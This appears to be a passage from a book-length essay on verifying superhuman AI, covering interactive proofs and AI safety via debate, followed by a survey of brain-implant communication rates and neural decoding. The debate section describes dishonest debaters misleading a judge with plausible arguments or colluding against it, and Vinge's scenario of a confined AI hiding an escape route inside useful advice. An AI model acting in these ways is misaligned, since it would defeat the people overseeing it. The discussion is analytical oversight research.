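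The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules of the game and from playing against itself, so its learning program, the rules and the random numbers it drew determine everything it learned. Since a short program can generate suitable random numbers, the whole strategy has a very short description in Kolmogorov's sense. Reading that description teaches a Go player almost nothing, because the strategy appears only after a vast amount of computation. The physicist Charles Bennett used the term "logical depth" for the time it takes to compute something from a short description. Kolmogorov complexity ignores that time, which is another difficulty for Li. Logical depth may be the larger obstacle for people trying to understand an AI.

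Queloz and Beckmann also argue that people care whether someone understands because it helps them decide whom to trust. A patient can't watch a surgeon perform a thousand operations, but can ask why this operation is necessary and what would change if the scan had looked different. Good answers suggest that the surgeon will cope with an unusual case. This test could fail with an AI, which might be extremely reliable but unable to state any principle a person could follow, or might produce fluent explanations that have little to do with how it decides.

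People who have to approve such a system need a way to know whether they understand it well enough. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether the decision-maker can reason about the system, explain it, predict it, challenge claims about it and revise their view. The decision-maker also writes down what they don't understand and whether it matters. They don't have to follow every computation, but they do have to know which parts they are taking on trust. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for two scenarios but have not yet given them to anyone.

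### Checking an answer you could not have found

People can often confirm an answer that they had no hope of finding. Try to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. The obvious method is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each following prime until one goes in exactly, which happens at the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking takes one multiplication:

83 × 97 = 8,051

A quicker way to find the factors is to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who never spots this can still check that the factors are right, but the check doesn't show how the other person found them.

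The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors together in a fraction of a second.

Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that many problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly is an open question known as P versus NP. For people dealing with a superintelligence, it is enough that the machine can find answers they can't, for whatever reason, and that they can check those answers.

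Some claims have no short proof to check. A machine can prove that a number has two factors by showing them. But to prove that White can force a win from some position in a long game, it would have to give a reply to every possible defence, and writing them all down could take more paper than exists.

### Questioning a prover

In 1985, computer scientists introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks a claim by questioning a far more powerful prover that might be lying. The verifier chooses its questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them.

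Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The friend will always answer correctly if the balls differ in colour, but otherwise can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers she can be practically certain that the balls are different, though she still can't see the difference.

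The method for mathematical claims uses the same idea with algebra. Take the formula

g(x, y) = 2xy + 3x + y + 1

and add up its values for every combination in which x and y are 0 or 1. The correct total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 14. Suppose that a prover claims it is 15, and the verifier doesn't want to add up all the terms.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x alone that gives the total over both values of y. The honest formula is 8x + 3. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 3 and 11, which add up to 14, so the liar has to send something else. It sends 9x + 3, whose values are 3 and 12, and these add up to 15 as required.
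2. The verifier picks a random number, say 50, and puts it in place of x. The liar's formula gives 453, while the true value is 403. The liar is now committed to defending 453.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y when x is 50. The honest one is 101y + 151, but its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 403. The liar needs 453, so it sends 151y + 151.
4. The verifier picks another random number for y, say 7. The liar's formula gives 1,208. The verifier works out g(50, 7) from the original formula, gets 858, and rejects the claim.

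The liar fails because two different straight lines cross at most once. A false formula can match the true one at only one value, and if the verifier chooses from a million values, the liar has at most a one-in-a-million chance per round that the verifier picks it. With two variables the method saves no work. With 100 variables of the same kind, the total has 2^100 terms, or about 10^30, which no computer could add up one by one. The verifier still needs only 100 rounds and a single evaluation of the original formula, and a lie survives with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. (A larger range of random numbers makes that as small as the verifier likes.)

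In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, showed how far this kind of questioning can reach. His theorem is

IP = PSPACE

IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that a verifier with limited time can settle by questioning a prover of unlimited power. PSPACE is the set that a computer can settle with limited memory, however long it takes. "Limited" means that the time or memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Many questions about who can force a win in a game belong to PSPACE. A game of 80 moves with 30 options at each has around 10^118 possible courses, but a computer can examine them one at a time and store only the current one. That search would outlast the universe, but with a strong enough prover to question, the verifier could have a reliable answer in a reasonable time.

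A verifier can check a prover's claims without trusting the prover or being anywhere near as clever. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think a lesser mind can hold a greater one to account.

### Replacing random questions with an opponent

People can't turn most of what they want to know into algebra. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI choose the questions instead. Two systems argue for different answers in short statements, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. Each is trying to win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

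Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a ledger with a million entries. The defender says the total is correct, and the critic says it is too high. The judge can't add up a million numbers, so the defender has to commit to a total for each half of the ledger, and the critic says which half contains an error. They divide the disputed half in the same way, and after 20 divisions they are arguing about one entry. The judge can tell who was right by comparing that entry with a receipt.

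Irving and colleagues show that, if both sides play perfectly, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE for a judge with limited time. If a single AI handed over its evidence instead, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, where the evidence is short enough to check directly. They also tried a toy version in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels of an image. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest debater and a dishonest one took turns choosing them.

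Perfect play is a strong assumption, since the critic of the ledger has to know which half contains the error. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could exploit this by building a long argument in which every step looks plausible but the conclusion is false. An honest opponent might know that the conclusion is false and that some step must be wrong, without being able to say which one. The judge then has to weigh a detailed argument against a general complaint. Two debaters might also do better by cooperating against the judge than by exposing each other, if their training left them any way to cooperate.

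### Questions with no last line to check

Every method so far ends with something the weaker party can settle alone, whether a multiplication, one value of a formula, or an entry in a ledger. The question also has to be precise enough to have a right answer. "Is 8,051 the product of 83 and 97?" meets both conditions, but "Would this tax reform leave people better off in 20 years?" meets neither. Two debaters could narrow the argument to a disagreement about how employers will respond in ten years' time, but the judge would have no record to check. They might also find they disagree about what "better off" means, which the judge has to decide rather than check.

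People can check the answers to some of these questions by waiting. A trial can show whether a new drug works without anyone knowing why, but it takes years, and by then the people who needed the drug may have died. If the machine proposes something irreversible, people would learn whether it was a mistake only when they could no longer undo it.

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely use its results after examining them. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that would also set them free. The masters might confirm that the advice did what they had asked for and still miss the escape, because they hadn't thought to test for it.

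A pair of factors can't hide unexpected consequences, because there is nothing to know about two numbers beyond their product and a few other facts that anyone can look up. A design for a power station has thousands of consequences besides the electricity. People can list the ones they care about and demand a proof that those will be acceptable, and a weak verifier could check that proof. But people have to write the list themselves, and the machine may know of consequences they have never imagined.

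## What brain implants can read and write today

Brain implants now let some paralysed people write faster than many people type on a phone, but nobody has yet used one to communicate as fast as a healthy person talks. The results therefore can't settle whether Musk is right that people have more to say than their voices can convey. They do show how much of an implant's bandwidth its user can turn into messages, and how little information anyone can send into the brain.

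### Turning attempted speech into text

A man with ALS, whom researchers call T15, has used a speech implant in daily life for nearly two years. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. While he tries to talk, a decoder estimates every 80 milliseconds which of 39 speech sounds he is attempting. Language models then pick the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

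*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that a man used his brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, mostly without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated at an average of 56 words per minute with the implant, compared with 6 to 7 using a head-controlled mouse or an expert interpreter.

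By the typist's formula, 12 words per minute come to 1 bit per second, so his rate was

56 / 12 ≈ 4.7 bits per second

His accuracy depends on the test. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right. In ordinary use, he marked 53 per cent of his 183,060 sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13 per cent, and rated 26 per cent mostly correct, which leaves about 8 per cent wrong. He often ran several sentences together, and one wrong word meant the whole utterance was not exactly right. He also gave up some accuracy for comfort. In tests with an older decoder, his accuracy exceeded 99 per cent when he tried to speak aloud, at 31 words per minute. When he silently mouthed the words, which he found less tiring, he reached 50 words per minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent.

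Neuralink has reported a higher speed from much less testing. On 28 October 2026 it announced that one participant with ALS had reached 75 words per minute, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong and a vocabulary of the same size. *«Телепатия»* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that he reached this speed in his first week, and that Neuralink called it comparable to conversation but gave no direct comparison.

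Before errors, 75 words per minute is 6.25 bits per second. Errors cost more than the wrong words themselves, because the reader also doesn't know which words are wrong. With an error rate of 5.8 per cent, that doubt costs about 0.32 bits per word, and not knowing what the wrong words should have been costs up to 0.29 more:

5 − 0.32 − 0.29 ≈ 4.4 bits per word, or about 5.5 bits per second

This is a pessimistic estimate, since a reader can often spot a wrong word and guess the right one.

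An error rate also means little without the size of the vocabulary. In *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) compare two hypothetical decoders for a user who might want any of 1,000 equally likely words. The first has a vocabulary of only 50 of those words but decodes them without error, while the second covers all 1,000 and is right half the time. Their measure multiplies the information a decoder conveys about words in its vocabulary by the chance that the intended word is in that vocabulary. The first decoder conveys 0.28 bits per intended word and the second 3.98.

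On this measure, a 50-word system from 2021 conveyed less than 5 per cent of the information in the words of everyday spoken English. A 125,000-word system from 2023 conveyed 72 per cent, and an earlier version of T15's system conveyed 94 per cent in 2024.

Jayalath and colleagues also criticise the field's standard formula, which treats every word as equally likely and so gives a decoder as much credit for "the" as for "thyroid". For Neuralink's speech result, that formula gives about 19.5 bits per second, three times the figure from Shannon's estimate.

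Stanford University's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes the 2023 system, which decoded about 24 per cent of its user's words wrongly. The best reported speed has since risen by only about a fifth, but the error rate has fallen by three-quarters.

### Why a cursor's bits are different

Neuralink's best-known record is for moving a cursor, at 11.32 bits per second, reported in October 2026. That looks almost twice as fast as its speech result. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that participant P15 set the record, up from 10.39, and that Neuralink says it beats most able-bodied people. Tesla North relays Neuralink's estimate that an able-bodied person uses a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. The record figures come from the company's own publication, and laboratories differ in tasks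 and scoring.

In the usual cursor test, a computer highlights one cell of a grid at random and the user clicks on it. For a grid with N cells,

rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / time

Each correct click on a 30-by-30 grid, for example, counts as log₂ 899, or about 9.8 bits. A rate of 11.32 bits per second would mean about 69 correct clicks per minute, after subtracting the wrong ones.

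Each click counts for its full number of bits because the target is random. Clicking letters on a screen keyboard to write English takes just as much effort per click, but each click conveys only about one bit, by Shannon's estimate.

A cursor's bit rate can be much higher than the rate at which its user types English. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017) tested three people in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*. According to Scientific American, the participants' cursor rates were 3.7, 2.2 and 1.4 bits per second. The fastest typed about 39 characters per minute, or 0.65 bits per second of English. At the same ratio, P15's 11.32 bits per second would give about 120 characters per minute, or 2 bits per second of English. A better keyboard or word prediction could raise that, but the rate would have to triple to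 match Neuralink's speech result.

A more direct way to type is to decode attempted finger movements. In a BrainGate experiment published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026, two paralysed people tried to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that 30 sentences were enough to calibrate the decoder. One participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. The other was slower, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink claims 40 words per minute for a similar method.

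*Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that healthy people type 115 characters per minute on a smartphone and speak 90 to 170 words per minute. The table converts all text rates the same way, without subtracting errors.

| User | People tested | Random targets, bits per second | English, bits per second | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
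| BrainGate cursor, 2017 | 3 | 1.4–3.7 | 0.65 for the fastest | subtracted from the target score |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 1 | – | 5.2 | about 24% of words |
| BrainGate finger typing, 2026 | 2 | – | 1.8 for the faster | 1.6% of words |
| T15 at home, 2026 | 1 | 2.9 | 4.7 | about 8% of sentences wrong |
| Neuralink speech, 2026 | 1 | – | 6.25 | 5.8% of words |
| Neuralink cursor record, 2026 | 1 | 11.32 | about 2 (extrapolated) | subtracted from the target score |
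| Healthy person with a phone | – | – | 1.9 | – |
| Healthy person with a mouse | – | 8–10 (Neuralink's figure) | – | – |
| Healthy speaker | – | – | 7.5–14 | – |

T15's rate is the most useful for judging conversation because he was composing his own sentences. In the cursor test, the user clicks on targets the computer has already selected.

Neuralink hopes to reach 140 words per minute, or nearly 12 bits per second. This would restore speech at an ordinary pace but not exceed it, so even complete success would not show whether people can communicate much faster than they talk.

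Better hardware may already be bringing smaller gains. Most of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled out of his brain after surgery. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, on the fan site ElonX, reports that he still reached 9.51 bits per second with about 15 per cent of his electrodes working. P15's record is only a fifth higher. This is weak evidence, because the two people may differ in skill and the decoders have improved, but it fits Jiang's prediction that a person gains less from extra channels once the decoder works well.

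### Two hundred bits per second in sheep

Paradromics measured its figure of more than 200 bits per second, almost 20 times P15's record, in sheep. Its engineers put an implant with 421 recording channels in each animal's auditory cortex, the area that processes sound, and played rapid sequences of tones. A neural network then predicted the tones from the recordings. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 201.9 bits per second in one sheep and 230.1 in another, nine or ten months after surgery.

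The rate was highest with tones of about 10 milliseconds. If the tones followed one another without gaps, the sheep heard about 100 per second, and the decoder recovered about 2 bits from each, enough to tell four equally likely tones apart without a mistake.

The engineers chose the tones, and the sheep only had to hear them. A person with the same implant might produce an equally high score by listening to the same sounds, but could not name 100 tones or make 100 decisions per second. The score therefore measures the device's capacity, not how fast anyone can communicate. Decoding is harder in T15's case because he has to produce the brain activity himself.

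Paradromics also used the tones to send text. According to the company's *Think Fast*, the engineers gave each character its own sequence of five tones, and the decoder turned the recording back into words at a skilled reader's pace. At 10 milliseconds per tone, that would be 20 characters, or only about 20 bits of English, per second. The longer code made errors rare but used up some of the capacity.

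The high capacity is still useful. The rate rose with the number of channels, although the cursor results hint otherwise, and Paradromics argues that cursor control is too simple a task to reveal such differences. Spare capacity can also allow a faster response. The device still achieved more than 100 bits per second with a total delay of only 11 milliseconds. T15 waits a median of 1.8 seconds after he stops talking for the final version of his sentence, although provisional words appear as he speaks. According to the technology site Live in the Future, surgeons implanted the Paradromics device in a person for the first time in June 2026. The recipient has lost her speech, so her results would show how much of the capacity a user can turn into words.

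### Sending signals into the brain

Devices that write to the nervous system have worked best when they feed an existing sense. A cochlear implant has around 12 to 22 electrodes in the inner ear. A processor divides sound into bands of pitch, and each electrode stimulates the auditory nerve according to how loud its band is. Voices sound robotic to many people at first. After months of practice, most adults who lost their hearing later in life can follow speech in a quiet room. Music and noisy restaurants remain difficult, partly because current spreads through the fluid of the inner ear, so neighbouring electrodes excite many of the same nerve fibres.

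About 20 electrodes can deliver a conversation because the listener's knowledge of the language makes up for much of the missing detail. By the survey's estimate for listening, a conversation carries roughly 13 bits per second.

Useful touch feedback also takes little information. In 2021 researchers in Pittsburgh reported on a paralysed man who moved a robotic arm with his thoughts. They had placed 64 electrodes in the part of his cortex that handles touch, and stimulated it through them when the robot's fingers met an object. He felt sensations such as pressure or tingling that seemed to come from his own hand. With this feedback, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to about 10. The stimulation conveyed only roughly where the robot was touching something and how hard, but he no longer had to judge its grip by eye.

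Vision is harder because a useful picture needs many separate points. In Spain, researchers put 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. Stimulation made her see spots of light, and the researchers could show her some letters by combining spots. A newer implant in the retina has 378 light-sensitive pixels, which receive an infrared image from a pair of glasses. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year could read substantially more of an eye chart. They saw shapes without colour and had to practise interpreting them.

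Nobody has reported a device that delivered a fact or concept directly to a person's brain. The closest experiments strengthen or alter existing memories. In 2018 a team in the United States recorded epilepsy patients' brains as they memorised pictures, then stimulated each patient's brain with patterns based on that patient's own successful attempts. Recall improved by about a third, but the patients had learned the pictures by looking at them.

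Researchers have gone further in mice. In 2013 a group at MIT used genetic engineering to label the neurons that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. They reactivated those neurons with light while giving the mouse shocks in a different box, and it later froze in fear in the first one. This gave the mouse something like a false belief, but the group built it from the animal's own memory of the first box, so they could not have given it a memory of a box it had never seen.

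A person with touch electrodes could learn Morse code and receive any fact that way. But they would have to read the message pulse by pulse, much more slowly than with their eyes.

### What stands in the way of a wider channel

Adding channels creates more heat, because the implant uses energy to measure and transmit each signal. Engineers usually try to keep the surrounding tissue from warming by more than about a degree. If the hypothetical 1,000-channel implant, which records 200 million bits per second, used a ten-billionth of a joule to transmit each bit, sending everything would take 0.02 watts. With a million channels, it would take 20 watts, about as much as the whole brain uses. Designers can avoid most of this power use by having the implant detect neurons' pulses and send only a count, but the decoder then doesn't receive the rest of the recording.

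Electrodes also injure the tissue they enter. They can cut small blood vessels, and scar tissue may push neurons out of range. Flexible threads move with the brain, which should reduce the damage, but they can slip out, as happened with Neuralink's first patient. Devices that stimulate have to limit the current, because too much can harm neurons or cause a seizure. Scarring doesn't always ruin a recording, though. More than 90 per cent of the electrodes in each of T15's four arrays still picked up pulses after 19 months, and Paradromics reports stable signals from a research device in sheep over more than four years.

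Even a healthy electrode doesn't record exactly the same signal every day. It may shift slightly, or nearby neurons may change how they fire. Because of this drift, a decoder trained last month starts to make mistakes. Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes per week recalibrating. The company has now trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, most of them without labels showing what the person was trying to do. The model learns patterns that recur despite the noise, which gives the decoder a steadier signal. Chip.pl reports that this cut calibration from 10 minutes per day to 10 minutes per week for some participants, and that one decoder still worked about 20 months after calibration.

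Some of what a decoding model learns carries over between people. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink moved a model from one participant to another, keeping 99 per cent of its weights fixed, and that the transferred model outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. But more data can't recover activity that the electrodes never picked up. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025), which trained a model on 2,000 hours of data from more than 30 monkeys and people, found benefits on eight tasks but concluded that larger models were unlikely to overcome the differences between sensors.

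Coverage may be the hardest limit to remove. T15's four arrays are each about 3 millimetres square, so together they cover roughly 40 of the cortex's approximately 200,000 square millimetres, or about one part in 5,000. More electrodes in the same place would record his attempts to speak in finer detail, but to record most other kinds of mental activity, surgeons would also have to implant electrodes elsewhere.

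Sensors outside the skull need no surgery and cover much more of the brain than implants, but the signals that reach them are weak and blurred. The non-surgical systems that Jayalath and colleagues compared conveyed 0.3 to 3.6 per cent of the information in everyday words, while T15's implant conveyed 94 per cent. Their task was also easier in one respect, because they decoded what people were hearing or watching instead of what those people wanted to say.

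### Handing the task to an agent

An implant user can get more done at the same data rate if the computer needs fewer instructions. In October 2026 Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with ALS and connected his implant to Grok, an AI agent from Musk's AI company. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* reports that he silently says "Hey Neuralink" and describes a task, and Grok then operates the computer to carry it out. The engineers also made the system detect when he was trying to speak, so he no longer needed a button to start and stop the decoder.

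Suppose he wants to move a dental appointment. On his own, he might have to search his calendar, find the dentist's address and write a 40-word email, which would take 32 seconds at 75 words per minute, plus the time spent clicking. If he tells the agent "Move my dental appointment to next Tuesday afternoon", he sends eight words, or about 40 bits, in 6.4 seconds. His throughput is the same, but each bit achieves more because the agent uses his files and its general knowledge to find the address and write the email.

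Mistakes also achieve more. If each word has a 5.8 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all eight are right is

0.942⁸ ≈ 62 per cent

Some errors would be harmless, but replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" would not. The agent could ask him to confirm the day, and he would have to read the question and answer with one bit. Neuralink hasn't said how often the agent gets a task wrong. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company has tried these prototypes with only one participant and has published no detailed figures on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

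A healthy person can give the same agent the same order by voice or keyboard, so the saving comes from the agent, not the implant. The saving is largest when the user doesn't care how the agent does the job. If the man wanted to write to a brother he hadn't spoken to in years, Grok could produce a fluent letter from one short command, but he would still have to tell it what he wanted to say, at 75 words per minute.

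## How much neuroscience a closer connection would need

Engineers built decoders for attempted speech without first working out how the brain represents language. It is less clear what they would need to connect a machine to beliefs, plans and half-formed ideas. Enough recordings might be sufficient if the brain adapts to the device. Another view is that engineers would first need a theory of how brains represent thought, which nobody has. If that view is right, Musk's wider channel would require a scientific breakthrough as well as better electrodes.

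### How a decoder learns without a theory

A decoder learns from pairs, each consisting of a recording and what the person was trying to do at the time. Suppose a paralysed man has an implant with two electrodes, and a screen tells him which way to try to move his hand. When he tries to move right at 5 centimetres per second, the first electrode picks up 9 pulses and the second picks up 4. When he tries to move left at the same speed, the counts are 4 and 9. A program then looks for two weights that fit both cases:

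9w₁ + 4w₂ = 5

4w₁ + 9w₂ = −5

The solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. If the next counts are 7 and 5, the decoder moves the cursor right at 2 centimetres per second. The program works without information about why neurons near the first electrode fire more for movements to the right.

Real recordings are noisy, so no set of weights fits every example. The program finds the weights that give the smallest total squared error over thousands of examples. A neural network uses many layers of these sums instead of one, but it learns from pairs in the same way.

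Meta took this approach with Brain2Qwerty v2, which works from outside the skull. Nine volunteers each typed for 10 hours, producing about 22,000 sentences in all, while a scanner measured the magnetic fields their brains produced. Meta let the network learn from the raw signals instead of having engineers specify which neural events to look for.

Recordings of abstract thought are hard to label. Researchers know what a volunteer is trying to say during training because they have put the sentence on a screen. They can't make someone have a vague suspicion on cue, and they would struggle to confirm that it was the right one. A network can learn regularities from unlabelled recordings, as Neuralink's does, but someone still has to find out what those regularities mean.

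### How the brain adapts to a device

The user learns too. T18, the faster of BrainGate's two finger typists, typed by attempting 30 different finger movements that he couldn't physically make. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that he started at 30 to 40 characters per minute and reached 110 with practice. The decoder's design stayed the same throughout, and its accuracy was stable even though it had more training data in later sessions. Most of the gain therefore probably came from T18 getting better at attempting the movements.

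Monkeys provide a cleaner test because researchers can leave the decoder unchanged. In *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning*, two macaques used a fixed decoder to steer a cursor. Over roughly 2,250 trials, they hit more targets and reached them faster, and the improvement could only have come from the monkeys.

An engineer can therefore start with a rough translation and let the user's brain adapt to some of its errors. McConaghy's plan for a silicon co-processor depends on this adaptation. If the co-processor and the brain learned to work together from the start, nobody would have to specify the format in which they communicated. The plan would fail if the brain adapted too little or too slowly.

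### Models trained on many brains

Engineers need less data from each user if they first train on recordings from other people, or even other species. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, used about 98 hours of recordings from people and 269 hours from monkeys. They hid parts of each recording and trained a network to fill them in, which requires no labels. They then trained the network to recognise speech sounds and connected it to a language model that wrote the sentences.

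Pretraining helped most when labelled examples were scarce. For imagined speech, Zhang and colleagues had only 500 sentences from one person and 712 from another, all from a 50-word vocabulary. Pretraining reduced the word error rate by 39 to 45 per cent compared with the same kind of network trained from scratch.

The system still needed separate input and output layers for each person, because the same electrode number picks up different neurons in different brains. For attempted speech, it also used 12,100 labelled sentences from T12, who has the Stanford implant, and 10,948 from T15. The pretraining data included recordings from these two people, so the results don't show how well the system would work for someone new. Zhang and colleagues found that human recordings helped more than monkey recordings, probably because the monkeys had been reaching for things rather than trying to speak.

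*MAS-BIT* (2026) uses one model for both participants. It got 6.9 per cent of words wrong on T12's test recordings and 3.6 per cent on T15's. Zhang and colleagues' system, which also decodes sentences directly from brain activity, had error rates of 15.7 and 11.1 per cent. The two systems differ in other ways, so sharing a model may not explain the lower error rates. But the results show that one model can work well for two people if it has learned from both.

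Movement decoders show a similar pattern. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* reports that pretraining on a large collection of monkey and human recordings still helped when as much as 90 minutes of data from a new task was available. According to The News International, Neuralink has so far built its models mainly from each participant's own recordings. Chip.pl describes combining data from many people as a longer-term aim.

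### Why thoughts are harder to share than movements

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that brains, unlike computers, don't store information in a standard format. Each brain develops its own way of representing concepts, and the meaning of a concept is probably spread over many neurons. If one woman learned that whales are mammals from a museum visit and another learned it from a film, each connects the belief to different things she knows. Even if an engineer could record every neuron involved in the first woman's belief, copying the pattern into the second woman's brain would probably not reproduce the first woman's belief there.

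Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists are still far from decoding the "data format" of thought, belief and experience. A device that loaded knowledge faster than a person can read would have to fit that knowledge into the person's existing beliefs and skills.

Decoding attempted movement and speech avoids much of this problem. Two people may reach the decision to say "whale" in very different ways, but both brains must send commands to similar muscles to produce the same sounds. Surgeons know roughly where those commands originate, and researchers can show the intended word on a screen. Zhang and colleagues got fewer errors with a language model trained on audio than with text-only models of similar size. This suggests that their system depends heavily on the sounds of words, which is very different from reading the thought behind them.

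The brain activity patterns for movement also seem to last. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* describes a paralysed woman whose brain activity still represented her fingers much as an able-bodied person's does. She knew which fingers the decoder confused, but the patterns for those fingers didn't become more distinct over weeks of use. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) tested two people who imagined reaching for targets over periods of 1,106 and 871 days. The researchers found the same underlying patterns after mathematically aligning recordings from different days.

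Individual neurons can change their roles even when behaviour stays the same. *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017) tracked neurons for a month as mice ran through a familiar virtual maze. Each neuron's activity had a fairly stable relationship to the task within a day, but over weeks, different neurons came to carry the information. The activity of the whole group kept similar statistical properties.

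A decoder can cope with such changes by realigning itself, as Bashford and colleagues' decoder did. These changes may be a bigger problem for a device that writes to the brain. Stimulating the same neurons a month later might no longer convey the same thing, so the device would have to track each user's changing format.

### Learning to produce new patterns

Engineers could avoid some of this work if the user's brain learned the machine's format instead. In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues tested how far brains can adapt. They recorded 85 to 91 neural units, each the pulses picked up by one electrode, while two monkeys moved a cursor with their brain activity. The units' activity tended to rise and fall together in certain combinations, about ten of which accounted for most of the shared activity. The researchers then changed how the decoder translated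 activity into movement. The monkeys could handle some changes with their existing combinations, while others required new ones.

An imaginary brain with four neurons shows the difference. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always change together, by an amount a, and neurons 3 and 4 always change together, by an amount b. The original decoder adds up each pair:

sideways speed = n₁ + n₂ = 2a

vertical speed = n₃ + n₄ = 2b

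If the researchers swap the two speeds, the monkey can still reach every target. It only has to learn to use the first pair for vertical movement and the second for sideways movement. Suppose they exchange neurons 2 and 3 in the formulas instead:

sideways speed = n₁ + n₃ = a + b

vertical speed = n₂ + n₄ = a + b

The two speeds are now always equal, so the cursor can move only along one diagonal. To reach the other targets, the monkey has to make the two neurons in at least one of the pairs fire differently from each other, which it has never done.

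In the real experiment, the monkeys regained good control within a few hundred trials when their existing combinations were enough, but their control remained poor when they needed new ones. Sadtler and colleagues made sure that both kinds of change were about equally disruptive at first and required similar adjustments from individual neurons. When they restored the original decoder at the end of each session, the monkeys briefly did worse with it after the first kind of change but not after the second. This suggests that the monkeys had learned something from the first kind that they then had to undo.

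This limit can change with practice. Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills* describes a later experiment in which researchers gave monkeys more time and some coaching. After about a week, a monkey could control the cursor with patterns it could not produce at the start. The researchers compare this to practising the finger movements for a difficult piano piece.

The order of the patterns is also hard to change. Pecchia, in *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*, reports that animals could not reverse a natural sequence of brain activity within one or two hours, even with a reward and visual feedback. People may have more freedom in some respects. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, two people using implants could hold their motor cortex activity steady when a long cursor movement required it, which a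 strict account of self-running sequences would not predict. This doesn't contradict the animal result, because holding a pattern is probably much easier than reversing a sequence.

All of these experiments involved moving a cursor or doing similar tasks, and nobody knows how long a brain would need to learn a machine's format for ideas. Reading gives some reason for optimism, since writing is an artificial format that nearly everyone can learn, but children take years to become fluent. If learning to communicate with an AI took as long, developers would have to keep the format stable while they replaced the system behind it many times.

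### Decoding the gist of a story

Experiments on meaning most strongly support the view that engineers can succeed without a theory. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin had three people each listen to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Blood flow takes about ten seconds to rise and fall after a burst of neural activity. A speaker can say more than 20 words in that time, so the team could not identify words from the scan one by one.

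The researchers first trained a model to predict how each person's brain would respond to a passage. To decode a new scan, they used a language model to propose several ways for the text to continue, and their program kept the ones whose predicted responses best matched the scan. When one person heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet", which keeps much of the meaning but gets the speaker wrong.

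The method also recovered some of the meaning when people silently imagined telling a story or watched films without sound. But people could defeat it by doing something else in their heads, such as naming animals. A decoder trained on one person did barely better than chance on another, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument.

Tang and Huth partly overcame that second limit in 2025. They scanned new participants for about an hour and trained a program to convert their brain responses into those of people who had already spent many hours in the scanner. The older decoders could then recover the gist of stories that the new participants heard. This worked even when the program was trained only on the new participants' responses to silent films. In the same year, Tomoyasu Horikawa used people's brain activity to generate written descriptions of video clips they watched or remembered.

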